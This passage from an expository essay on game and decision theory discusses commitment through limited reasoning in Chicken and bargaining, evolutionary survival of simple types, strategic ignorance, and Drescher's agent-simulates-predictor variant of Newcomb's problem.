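| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
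| 3 | Defect | 2 | 3 |

An opponent who always cooperates alternates between 3 and −5, for an average of −1. Defecting in state 1 earns 5, but the opponent must then cooperate through two defections to return to that state, for an average of about −1.67. Defecting all the time leads to −3. The best reply is therefore to always cooperate, even though the machine defects every other round and averages 4.

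The stronger player would do better if it too were a simple machine that everyone knew could only play tit for tat. The extortionate machine would fall into endless mutual defection against it, and the weaker player would get −3. The weaker player's best response would be to cooperate, so both players would get 3. The ability to find the best reply to any machine lowers the stronger player's payoff from 3 to −1, because the weaker player chooses its machine with that ability in mind. A dominant strategy is best against any given machine, but the machine the other player chooses depends on that strategy.

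Gilboa and Samet found the opposite in zero-sum games, where the unlimited player can push the limited player's long-run payoff down to the most the limited player could guarantee itself, even if its machine isn't connected.

Matching pennies shows why. When the opponent is a finite machine, the stronger player can list every such machine and predict each move using the first one that fits the play so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least one machine, and the opponent's machine is on the list, so the player makes only a limited number of mistakes and then wins every round. Extortion works by making resistance worse for the victim than compliance. In a zero-sum game, anything that hurts the opponent helps the machine, so the machine has no concession to offer in return for compliance.

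### Do simple types survive?

If a player who follows a fixed rule can beat one who thinks, thinkers might not take over a population. Evolutionary models test this by letting types with above-average payoffs multiply. Banerjee and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, studied populations in which some individuals play fixed strategies and others optimise. In one version, the optimisers know what their opponent will do.

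In a simple example based on Chicken, hawks always go straight and doves always swerve. Thinkers recognise the other driver's type and best-respond, and two thinkers play the mixed equilibrium. The table shows the payoff to the type in each row.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Thinker** | 1 | 4 | 2 |

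Without thinkers, the population settles at half hawks and half doves, who average 2 each. A thinker who joins them averages 2.5, so thinkers spread unless thinking lowers their payoff by more than 0.5. If thinking doesn't lower their payoff, they always do better than doves and eventually replace them. But they can't replace the hawks, who get 4 from every thinker they meet. The population ends up with two-thirds hawks and one-third thinkers, and everyone averages 4/3. The share of meetings that end in a crash rises from 25% to 47%.

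The hawks gain here because thinkers can identify them. Thinkers who know only how common each move is can't be exploited this way, but they also gain little from thinking. When half the population swerves, going straight and swerving both earn 2, so a driver who knows the proportions earns 2 like everyone else.

In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) proved more general results of this kind. "Dumb" players in Stahl's model always use the same strategy. Each level of "smart" player knows how all the lower levels behave and chooses accordingly. If there is a highest level of smartness, the dumb players never die out. Where the process settles down, dumb players whose fixed strategy happens to be good do as well as smart players. If smartness also has a maintenance cost that keeps rising with the level, the smartest types disappear.

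Dumb players who survive this way do so by luck, not through commitment. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) describes a result even less favourable to optimisers, in which players who best-respond to the previous generation fail to drive out others who inherit a dominated strategy.

*Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) studies types of players that differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Type 0 chooses at random, type 1 best-responds to type 0, and each higher type best-responds to a mixture of the types below it. In games like Chicken, when players can't see each other's types, no population made up of a single type is stable. Evolution leads the population to play the two moves in their equilibrium proportions, where deeper reasoning earns nothing extra.

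Mohlin then let deeper reasoners recognise shallower ones, and found what the paper calls a commitment advantage for the shallower reasoners. It appears in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each name a whole number, for example from 2 to 200. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. If they name the same number, each receives that number. Type 1, the shallower reasoner, names 196. A type 2 player who recognises type 1 names 195 and gets 197, leaving type 1 with 193. But two type 2 players recognise each other and, by assumption, play the game's only equilibrium, in which both name 2. In a population of type 2 players, a rare type 1 therefore gets 193 a game, while type 2 players get 2 when they meet each other.

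Shallow reasoning has no such reliable advantage in Chicken, because the payoffs determine whether it leads a driver to swerve or go straight. Type 1 picks the best move against a driver who swerves half the time, and with the payoffs used here the two moves tie. If a crash were worth −1, type 1 would swerve, and a deeper reasoner who foresaw this would go straight and get 4. If going straight against a swerving driver were worth 5, type 1 would go straight and the deeper reasoner would have to swerve. Mohlin reports that when types are visible and there are enough levels, all the reasoning types become equally common in games of this kind. That result fits games in which players who choose different moves do equally well, which is not true of Chicken.

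Most of these models also have fixed types play a single familiar game. In a new game, a hawk would need to know which move counts as going straight. Stahl conceded that smart players might do better if the game kept changing, though a dumb player could have a separate rule for each kind of game. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) studied a setting where new games keep appearing and argued that players who can work out what others want adapt more efficiently than players who learn each game by repetition.

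### Deciding not to think takes thought

Giving up the ability to predict an opponent helps an agent in some games and badly hurts it in others. Alice could check whether an AI would steal her savings. If she had visibly given up that ability, she would have had to walk away with nothing. An agent therefore has to do some reasoning about the game before it can decide which reasoning to avoid.

A can recognise a game of Chicken without predicting what B will do in it, so this isn't a contradiction. A designer can also do the reasoning in advance, or evolution can produce the same result. But if A's choice of whether to compute depends on predicting B, B's programmer can exploit that choice just as they could exploit A's choice of move. Suppose A first computes whether B would give way to a driver who can't compute, and gives up computing only if the answer is yes. B's programmer can then write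 a program that never gives way. A discovers this, keeps its ability to compute, and swerves for a payoff of 1. To avoid this, A would have to give up computing without checking how this particular B would respond.

By refusing to think, A gambles that B won't also go straight. Suppose a fraction r of opponents go straight whatever A does, and the rest give way to a driver who visibly won't compute. A then gets 4(1 − r) on average by refusing. If A thinks instead, A gets 1 against either kind of opponent, because those who would have given way now go straight. Refusing is better only if r is below 3/4, and if both drivers refuse, they crash.

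The commitment must also be hard to fake. The New Statesman mentions that a driver might feign drunkenness, and a sober driver who does this well gets the benefit without the handicap. In the population of two-thirds hawks and one-third thinkers, a newcomer who looks exactly like a hawk but swerves whenever the other driver looks like one would get 1 from hawks and 4 from thinkers. That is an average of 2, when everyone else averages 4/3. Such impostors would multiply until looking like a hawk no longer made anyone swerve.

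*Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players* (Banerjee and Weibull, 1993) gives a more general reason for caution. Using a broader model, it finds that some earlier examples were not robust. Those examples had suggested that evolution could settle outside Nash equilibrium when players respond to one another's visible type.

Mohlin acknowledges that a modeller who can assume that limits are visible can explain the survival of almost any departure from rationality. Mohlin's defence is that a better understanding of other minds is what lets a player see how others think. If that is right, A may not have to prove its limits to B. When B can run A's program, B can check whether the program ever tries to predict B's move. But B has to be sure that A will use this program, and that no second computer is predicting B's move for A.

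## Bargainers who cannot or will not work everything out

Schelling's claim that limits can be a source of power was about bargaining, and the ultimatum game is the simplest place to test it. A proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder either accepts the division or refuses it, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers a cent. Extra rounds don't help the responder if the proposer makes every offer and both know which round is the last. By backward induction, the responder accepts a cent in the first round, just as both players defect throughout a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

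### Losing track of the deadline

This backward induction fails if the responder can't tell which round it is. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) studies this case, with a proposer who knows the round and makes every offer.

Suppose there are two rounds and two possible deals. Each side gets 2 from the deal it prefers and 1 from the other, and both get 0 if the second round ends without agreement. A deal is worth the same in either round. The responder always accepts its own favourite and can't tell the rounds apart, so its strategy is a single number p, the probability of accepting the proposer's favourite (the "greedy" offer) in each round.

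If the responder could count, the proposer would make the greedy offer and the responder would accept it. With an absentminded responder, the game has three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer is greedy, responder accepts | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Proposer concedes at once, responder would refuse a greedy offer | 1 | 2 | 0 |
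| Both randomise | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1/8 |

In the second equilibrium, a responder who unexpectedly received a greedy offer would assume it was still round one and refuse, expecting to get 2 in the next round. This assumption is reasonable because a greedy offer can arrive in round two only if the proposer already made one in round one, which would take two surprises instead of one.

In the third equilibrium, the proposer starts with the greedy offer. If the responder refuses, the proposer repeats it half the time and concedes half the time. The responder accepts a greedy offer with probability 1/2, so repeating it in round two is worth ½ × 2 = 1 to the proposer, the same as conceding.

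The responder must also be indifferent between accepting and refusing a greedy offer. It receives one in round two a quarter as often as in round one, so when one arrives, it assigns a probability of 4/5 to being in round one. Refusing yields an average of ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ × 1 = 1.25 in round one and nothing in round two. The expected payoff from refusing is therefore 4/5 × 1.25 = 1, the same as from accepting.

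This responder gains 0.125 compared with one who can count, while the proposer loses 0.5. Together they lose 0.375, because one negotiation in eight fails, and each failure loses them a total payoff of 3.

Wittbrodt proves that the same behaviour is an equilibrium if the responder forgets nothing but commits in advance to one acceptance probability for all rounds. Against the proposer in the third equilibrium, such a rule earns the responder:

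p + (1 − p)(½ × p + ½ × 2) = 1 + p/2 − p²/2

This is 1 for a responder who always accepts or always refuses greedy offers, and is highest, at 1.125, when p = 1/2.

The model therefore also applies to bargainers who know the date. Wittbrodt's example is a collective bargaining committee whose mandate says which proposals it may accept, without a separate rule for each stage of the talks. If the other side understands the mandate, it can't count on a last-minute ultimatum working. The mandate would not have this effect if the committee could get a new one on the final night.

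In the equilibrium with delay, an absentminded responder has almost no advantage when the negotiation can run for many rounds. With ten rounds and the same payoffs, the responder still refuses the first offer half the time, agreement takes about two rounds on average, and only one negotiation in about 1,600 fails. But the proposer might concede only in the last round, which the talks rarely reach, so the responder's expected payoff is about 1.0001. The equilibrium in which the proposer concedes at once still gives the responder 2, but the model doesn't determine which equilibrium the parties will reach.

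The advantage also depends on the proposer having only two deals to offer. Wittbrodt considers a two-round version in which the parties can divide a sum of money in any proportion. If the responder expects a concession of x in round two, the proposer can offer slightly less than x in round one, and an impatient responder will take it. When the proposer's offers don't depend on earlier ones, this undercutting continues until the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts. Equilibria with delay exist only if neither side minds waiting at all.

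There is some evidence that people don't reason backwards from a deadline. Wittbrodt cites Johnson and colleagues (2002), who tracked which information people looked up during a three-round bargaining game. Their searches suggested that they looked only a short way ahead, though people trained in backward induction behaved much more as the theory predicts. This supports the idea that bargainers plan coarsely. But someone who looks only one round ahead would still recognize the last round and accept an offer of one cent in it.

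### When reading the offer takes effort

A responder who knows the deadline may still not know exactly what the offer is. Merger agreements and labour contracts are long, and reading one carefully takes time and money for lawyers. *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2020) models a seller who knows a product's quality and makes a single offer to a buyer, who can learn the quality or the price only by paying attention. Paying attention subtracts from the buyer's payoff an amount proportional to how much it reduces the buyer's uncertainty on average.

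An earlier version, *Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2018), includes the simpler case in which the buyer knows the quality and only the price takes attention. Suppose the product is worth $100 to the buyer and a unit of information costs $10 to absorb. The seller makes a single offer of $100, which the buyer accepts 90% of the time. A buyer who accepted every offer without reading it would soon pay more than $100. The seller averages $90 and the buyer gains nothing, so inattention hurts the seller without helping the buyer.

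The buyer does get a share of the gains from trade if the quality is also uncertain and attention takes little effort. A seller with a better product has more to lose from a refusal, so it offers a better bargain to make acceptance more likely. The buyer overpays for low quality and underpays for high quality, but gains on average. If attention takes too much effort, the two never trade.

In the 2018 version, the seller can keep making offers. As offers become more frequent and attention takes less effort, the buyer's expected gain approaches half the difference between the average quality and the lowest quality. If the product is equally likely to be worth $60 or $100, the average is $80, so the gain approaches $10. Yet a buyer who could see everything perfectly would gain nothing, because the seller would charge what the product was worth.

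The buyer has an advantage because the seller can't see the buyer's impressions of the product. A seller who can quickly make another offer is tempted to lower the price after each refusal, and a buyer who expects this is less willing to pay the first price.

Free information would therefore hurt this buyer. If an inspector revealed the quality beforehand, so that the buyer had only the price to study, the buyer's gain would fall from nearly $10 to nothing. Ravid also finds that the combined payoff of both sides would fall, because the harm from extra delay would outweigh the benefit of needing less attention.

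*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2023) studies players who know each other's preferences but see only a blurred signal of each offer. When one side makes all the offers, the responder can get a positive payoff if the proposer also sees that signal, but not if only the responder sees it. When the two sides take turns, each does better if its view of the other's offers is less precise and the other's view of its offers is more precise.

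### Computing what each side could do alone

Sometimes bargainers have to work out what a deal would be worth and how well they could do without one. In Larson and Sandholm's *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000), two delivery companies plan routes and could save money by pooling their deliveries. Good routes are so hard to find that a plan improves only as a company spends computer time on it. Each company can work on its own plan, the joint plan or the other company's plan.

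Computing is free in this model but has to stop at a deadline, so time spent on one plan can't be spent on the others. One company then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer on how to divide the value of its joint plan. If the other refuses, each uses its own plan.

A company that knows it will receive the offer should spend all its time on its own plan, whatever the other company does. The proposer has no reason to offer more than that plan is worth, so improving it is the only way to get a better offer.

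Suppose the receiver's plan will be worth 40 by the deadline, and the proposer has time to improve either its own plan to 50 or the joint plan to 100. If the proposer works on the joint plan and offers 40, it keeps 60, more than the 50 from its own plan, so the companies pool their deliveries. The receiver never uses its own plan, and computing it only raised the offer it received. If the joint plan could reach only 85, pooling would leave the proposer 45, so it would work on its own plan. It never divides its time between the two plans because it will use only one of them.

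When the results of computing are uncertain, the proposer may also want to work on the receiver's plan. Suppose the joint plan is worth 100, the proposer's own plan 30, and the receiver's plan either 20 or 60 with equal probability. Without computing further, the proposer does best to offer 20, which the receiver accepts half the time, for an average payoff of 55. If the proposer worked out the receiver's plan, it could always offer just enough, for an average payoff of 60. It should do this if the time needed would reduce the value of the joint plan by less than 5.

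A "deliberation equilibrium" is an equilibrium in which each agent's strategy covers what it computes as well as how it bids or bargains. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm apply the idea to bidders who can compute for as long as they like but pay for every step.

In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to them should bid that amount whatever the others do, so they have no reason to think about their rivals. This changes if a bidder must pay to learn the item's value. Suppose the item is worth either $0 or $40 to bidder B, with equal probability. It is worth either $20 or $50 to a rival, who knows which and bids accordingly. B can pay $3 to work out its own value and $1 to work out the rival's.

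| What B does | B's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Bids $20, its average value, without computing | $0 |
| Works out its own value, then bids | $2.00 |
| Works out the rival's value first, and its own only if the rival's is $20 | $2.50 |

B computes the rival's value first because half the time B learns that it can't profitably win, which saves the $3. Larson and Sandholm prove that bidders can compute their rivals' values in equilibrium in Vickrey auctions and in English auctions, where bidders call out rising prices. Bidders wouldn't do this in either auction if computing were free, even with a deadline. In first-price sealed-bid auctions, where winners pay what they bid, and Dutch auctions, where the price falls until someone accepts, bidders may compute their rivals' values whether or not computing is free.

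Computing a rival's value usually reduces efficiency, since bidders spend resources learning about one another instead of finding better uses for the item. In the example, however, it saves B money because it replaces a more expensive computation.

### When the other side might investigate

A deal can fail because one side might work something out, even if neither side does any computing. *Bargaining with endogenous information* (Dang 2008) studies take-it-or-leave-it offers for something whose value neither side knows, though either could pay to discover it.

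Suppose an asset is worth either $0 or $100 to its seller, with equal probability, and always $10 more to the buyer. Trading it would therefore create a gain of $10, as both sides know. The seller names a price, x, and only the buyer can investigate, perhaps by having accountants go through the records, at a price of c. The buyer's expected gains are:

buying without investigating: 60 − x

investigating and buying only a good asset: ½ × (110 − x) − c

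The buyer will buy without investigating only if the price is no more than 10 + 2c or 60, whichever is lower. The seller won't accept less than 50 from a buyer who hasn't investigated, because the asset is worth 50 to the seller on average.

| Price of investigating | What happens | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Buyer investigates and buys only a good asset, for $106 | $3 | $0 |
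| $10 | No investigation and no trade | $0 | $0 |
| $22 | Buyer buys without investigating, for $54 | $4 | $6 |
| $30 | Buyer buys without investigating, for $60 | $10 | $0 |

At $10, any price low enough to stop the buyer from investigating is too low for the seller. At higher prices the buyer would investigate and take only the good asset, for less than it is worth to the seller. So they don't trade, although they have the same information and know that a trade could benefit both.

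At $22, the seller lowers the price to discourage an investigation. The buyer doesn't investigate but gains $6 from being able to. In Dang's general results, too, payoffs don't rise or fall steadily with the price of information, the mere possibility of acquiring it can block trade, and the responder can capture part or all of the gain.

Tirole observed that a player may also think more when it expects others to anticipate that it will. Pavan and Tirole (2026), in *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition*, use "expectation conformity" for the general condition in which a player's incentive to change how much it thinks is stronger when others expect the change or make a similar change themselves.

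Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100 to its owner, and is worth $40 more than that to each of several competing buyers. Before they bid, the owner can secretly pay $10 to learn which value is correct.

If the buyers think the owner hasn't looked, they bid $90, the asset's average value to them. Looking would then let the owner keep a good asset instead of selling it for $90, for an average gain of ½ × $10 = $5. That gain is too small to justify looking, so the owner sells without looking and gets $90.

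If the buyers think the owner has looked, they expect only a bad asset to be for sale and bid $40. An owner who hasn't looked would then keep the asset, which is worth $50 on average. An owner who has looked would sell a bad asset for $40 and keep a good one, for an average of $70. Looking is now worth $20, so the owner pays the $10 to look and ends up with $60.

Both outcomes are equilibria, and the owner is $30 worse off in the second. Looking accounts for $10 of this, and the other $20 is the gain the owner misses by not selling a good asset. The owner would do better if it could prove that it hadn't looked.

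Pavan and Tirole show that when expectation conformity fails, there is only one equilibrium amount of thinking, whatever thinking costs. When it holds, some costs lead to several equilibria. An earlier version of their paper, *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition* (2022), reports that thinking is never self-fulfilling in this way in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The asset sale isn't such a game, because the parties together lose $40 whenever a good asset goes unsold.

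### Do people choose to stay ignorant?

If ignorance can improve a bargaining position, people might choose to stay ignorant. Poulsen and Roos (2010) tested this in *Do People Make Strategic Commitments?* with a demand game. Two players each claim part of a sum, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the sum.

Suppose the sum is $10. If the second player sees the first player's claim before responding, the first can claim $9, and the second does best to claim the remaining $1. If the first player knows that the second has refused to look, claiming $9 no longer forces the second to settle for $1, and an even split becomes a natural outcome. Poulsen and Roos let the second player commit beforehand not to see the claim, and participants learned to do so only after considerable time. The advantage of refusing free information is evidently hard to spot, even in this simple game.

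In *Strategic Ignorance in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013) examined ignorance on the proposer's side. Their proposers chose between two offers, one of which always paid the proposer more. Chance determined whether that offer was better or worse for the responder. Responders always knew which it was, while proposers knew in one version of the experiment but not in another. Ignorant proposers did better, because responders were more willing to accept an unfavourable offer from someone who couldn't have known it was unfavourable.

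This advantage differs from the one in the demand game because it depends on how the responder judges the proposer's intentions. A responder who cared only about money would accept either offer whatever the proposer knew. Ignorance serves here as an excuse, which might work less well if the responder knew that the proposer had chosen to be ignorant.

Strategic ignorance also works only if the other side recognises it and adjusts. In a trading game with costly information, Spurlino found that people are poor at predicting how well informed their opponents are. A buyer who stays ignorant to get a better offer may therefore get the same offer an informed buyer would, and know less about whether to accept it.

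## Predictors that a more powerful agent can outthink

Others may not notice a bargainer's ignorance, but a predictor that understands how an agent reasons can recognise such ignorance without observing the agent. It can do this even if the agent is the better reasoner.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is usually far more capable than the agent. The AI researcher Gary Drescher devised a version, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent is more capable. The predictor can't run the agent's program and has only a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing it can do. The agent can run the predictor's whole program and learn whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000.

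Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can run the predictor's program and learn whether the opaque box is full before choosing. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the agent takes both whatever it learns. The predictor can deduce this without following the agent's computation, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent correctly computes that the box is empty, takes both, and gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't run the predictor's program might have taken only the opaque box and found $1,000,000.

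Drescher meant this as a challenge to updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they learned certain facts. Such an agent takes only the million even if both boxes are transparent, because that policy looked best before the agent saw the money. But the usual updateless agent ignores only its observations and still uses the results of its calculations. It has already calculated the prediction by the time it compares policies, so no policy seems to affect the prediction.

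Soares and Fallenstein (2015), quoted in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a related game. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor and so writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1.

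Commenters pointed out that the game resembles Chicken. The weaker player needs to know very little about the stronger one and can allow for mistakes. In a smaller version, each player asks for $1 or $2, and both get nothing if they both ask for $2. Asking for $1 guarantees $1, but asking for $2 is worth more on average if the other player predicts that choice correctly more than half the time.

### What each side can prove

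Vladimir Slepnev, who works on decision theory, formally modeled Drescher's problem in 2011. In this model, the agent and the predictor learn about each other by searching for proofs.

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check whether a list is a proof, so it can search for proofs by trying every possible list in order of length. Programs work in exact steps, so if a program halts, its output can be proved even in a fairly weak system, by a proof that goes through every step of the run.

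The model uses two systems of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) covers whole numbers, and ZFC is the standard system for set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves is true, which PA can't prove about itself.

The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take these boxes, I get this much". It begins with $1,001,000 (the total in both boxes if the opaque one is full), then tries $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and acts on the first proof it finds. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

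In one version, the agent has the stronger axioms but a limited search. It checks every ZFC proof up to some length. The predictor searches PA for as long as it needs to find a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. My program always halts, so if I take one box, PA can prove it by writing out my run.
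2. PA proves only truths, so if PA proves that I take one box, I do.
3. The box is therefore full if and only if I take one box.
4. So taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.

This proof is short because it refers to the agent's computation without writing out the steps. The agent finds no proof of a better result, because if it found a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, it would take that act and get less, and ZFC would have proved something false. The agent takes one box, the predictor proves that it does, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

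Now swap the two searches. The predictor checks ZFC proofs up to a limited length, while the agent searches PA for long enough to write out the predictor's entire run. This time, the predictor can reason about the agent:

1. The agent will prove what is in the box by writing out my run.
2. If the box is full, the agent will prove that taking both yields $1,001,000, and will take both.
3. If the box is empty, the agent will prove that taking both yields $1,000 and will find no proof of anything better, so it will again take both.
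4. The agent therefore takes both boxes.

The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The two versions differ in whether the agent can search far enough to write out each step of the predictor's computation. In the first version it can't, so it knows only that the contents of the box will match its choice. In the second, it proves what the contents are, and its choice no longer seems to affect them.

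The swap also gives the agent weaker axioms, so it can no longer prove that the predictor is reliable. It would still take both boxes with stronger axioms. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in ZFC and can still write out the predictor's run, and the predictor leaves the box empty if it finds no proof. The agent again proves what is in the box, takes both, and gets $1,000.

In the second version, the agent can also prove that if it takes one box, it gets nothing. Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false, so this one is true because the agent will not take one box. But the agent can't learn from it what the predictor would have done with an agent that reasoned differently.

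### Is computing power to blame?

The case against computing power rests on five premises:

1. The agent can work out the prediction before it chooses.
2. Once it has done so, it treats the contents of the box as settled.
3. If the contents are settled, it takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can deduce all of this, so it leaves the box empty.
5. If the agent couldn't work out the prediction, it would take one box and the predictor would fill it.

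If they are all true, the ability to work out the prediction lowers the agent's payoff by $999,000.

The fifth premise is false for agents that follow causal decision theory, which judges acts only by what they cause. These agents take both boxes, so they get $1,000 with or without the ability. The loss falls on agents that would otherwise take one box, such as those that follow evidential decision theory. This theory judges an act by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had performed the act. Isaacs and Levinstein explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there.

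Being able to work out the prediction isn't enough to cause the loss either. An agent that can do this can follow any of four rules.

| If the prediction is "one box" | If the prediction is "both boxes" | Correct prediction | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
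| Take both | Take one | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

An agent that runs the predictor's program and then takes one box regardless of the result gets $1,000,000, provided the predictor can deduce this. So the agent loses because of its rule for acting on the result, and because the predictor knows that rule. Extra computing power matters because it leads an agent that would otherwise take one box to adopt the rule in the second row.

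The agent might be able to reject the second premise and not treat the contents as settled. Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, has an agent ask what would follow if its decision procedure had produced a different result. But a program's output is a mathematical fact, so the agent has to suppose that a mathematical falsehood is true. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box, which is an ordinary possibility. In Drescher's problem this would favour taking one box, since the predictor fills the box for agents of that kind. But an agent that has already proved that the box is empty would have to disregard that knowledge.

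Causal decision theorists such as Schwarz hold that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational even when the boxes are transparent, although people who take only one box end up richer. An agent that has run the predictor's program is in much the same position, because it already knows what the boxes contain. At that point evidential decision theory also recommends taking both, since the agent's choice is no longer evidence about the contents. This is a good defence of the final choice, but it doesn't make the ability to run the predictor's program worth having for an agent that would have taken one box without it.

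Another defence is that the problem is unfair. By one common standard, a problem is fair if an agent's payoff depends on what it chooses and not on how it reaches the choice. A problem in which the predictor rewarded agents only for choosing in alphabetical order would clearly fail this test. Drescher's problem fails it too, since two agents that both take one box can get different payoffs. An agent whose reasoning the predictor can follow finds $1,000,000, but one that reaches the same choice through a calculation too long for the predictor may find nothing.

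The problem looks fairer if the agent plays many times, because even a weak predictor can then learn from the agent's past choices. Fairness also matters more for evaluating decision theories than for deciding how much computing power to want. Opponents in Chicken and in bargaining respond to how an agent reasons too, and the agent can't avoid them on the grounds that they are unfair.

### Paying not to look

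If running the predictor's program is like looking into the box, an agent might do better to refuse the look. Philosophers had already found that evidential decision theory can recommend this. The two theories calculate the value of an act differently:

causal value of an act = Σ P(state) × U(act and state)

evidential value of an act = Σ P(state | act) × U(act and state)

Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails for the evidential version. Suppose the experimenter offers a free peek into the opaque box, and the predictor is just as accurate for people who receive this offer. An evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes after peeking, whatever it sees, and that taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Peeking therefore has the same expected payoff as taking both boxes without peeking. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid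 peeking. Even at 60% accuracy, the lowest Skyrms considers, it would pay up to $199,000.

Good's proof uses the same probabilities whether an agent chooses now or learns first. An evidential agent can't do this, because deciding to look changes the probability that the box is full. Pruss (2026) sets out an extension of Good's theorem that explicitly assumes the case is not like Newcomb's problem.

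An evidential agent that could choose whether to run Drescher's predictor would refuse for the same reason. If the predictor could deduce this, the agent would get $1,000,000 despite its superior computing power. The agent in the formal model has no such choice, because it starts searching for proofs without first deciding whether to.

Critics of evidential decision theory may see such refusals as a flaw. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells considers a student who ought to study for a test and wonders whether they could do something to remove that obligation. Wells suggests that this is impossible, but shows that under evidential decision theory it is possible and sometimes advisable.

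*Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (Maher 2022, first published in 1990) shows that causal decision theory can also recommend avoiding free evidence. This can happen when an agent's act is evidence of something the act doesn't cause, and the agent can't control its later choices.

For example, suppose an agent is deciding whether to read a free but useless report, and thinks some event has a 50% chance of happening. The event usually happens to the kind of agent that reads such reports, so if the agent reads this one, it will raise its estimate to 90%. It will then pay 80 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. But reading the report doesn't cause the event. By the agent's present estimate, the bet is worth only 50 cents, so it would lose 30 cents on average by reading the report. If the agent could decide now not to buy the bet, it could safely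 read the report.

People may even avoid free evidence when there is no predictor. Ahmed and Salow give an example based on the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices that conflicts with expected utility theory. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets and can choose between two prize schemes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
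| **Risky** | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |

Many people choose the safe scheme, but many of them would choose the risky one if tickets 12 to 100 paid nothing under either scheme. Once they learn that the ticket is no higher than 11, the two decisions become identical, so people with both preferences must reverse one of them. Someone who would switch to the risky scheme after learning this might pay $1 to choose the safe one without learning anything about the ticket.

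### Choosing a policy before thinking it through

Ahmed and Salow replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, rather than with advice to stay ignorant. The agent chooses in advance from all the rules that assign an act to each possible answer. As in Good's proof, this can't be worse than choosing a single act, because some of the rules assign the same act to every answer. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer, since it could program a computer to place the right bet.

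They don't apply this principle to predictors, but in Drescher's problem the possible rules are the four in the earlier table. An evidential agent that chose one of these rules before working out the prediction would choose to take one box whatever the prediction was.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes a similar remedy. The remedy uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a kind of betting market and improves them the longer it runs. An agent with time for n steps first runs the inductor for a much smaller number, f(n). It uses the resulting rough probabilities to choose a policy, which specifies how to act on what the inductor later concludes. It then runs the inductor for the full n steps and follows the policy.

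Suppose the agent can compute for a million steps and the predictor for 10,000, and the agent chooses its policy after 100. The predictor can reproduce that choice, though not the rest of the agent's thinking. At 100 steps, the agent hasn't yet worked out the prediction, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on its policy. Its best policy is then to take one box.

The best policy also depends on how the predictor responds. If it fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance that the agent will take one box, the agent should take one box slightly more than 95% of the time, which earns almost $1,000,050 on average. If the amount in the box is proportional to that probability, the agent should always take one box.

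The agent still benefits from its later reasoning, because a policy can use that reasoning wherever it helps. Severely limiting the agent's computing power would protect it from this predictor but make it worse at everything else.

The method's weakness is that it doesn't specify how early to choose. If the agent waited for 50,000 steps, it would already have worked out the prediction and would take both boxes. If it chose after five steps, its probabilities might be too poor to identify a sensible policy. One of abramdemski's suggestions is to let f(n) be the logarithm of n, which is about 20 (in base 2) for a million steps. The results concern what happens as n grows without limit, so they don't establish that 20 steps would be enough for any particular agent.

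The right moment also varies by problem. Suppose someone calculates a distant digit of pi. If it is even, they pay $10,000 to anyone who would have given them $100 had it been odd. Before calculating the digit, an agent should expect to gain $4,950 from a policy of paying. Once it knows the digit is odd, paying only loses it $100. The agent therefore has to choose its policy before it can calculate the digit, and the easier the digit is to calculate, the earlier it must choose.

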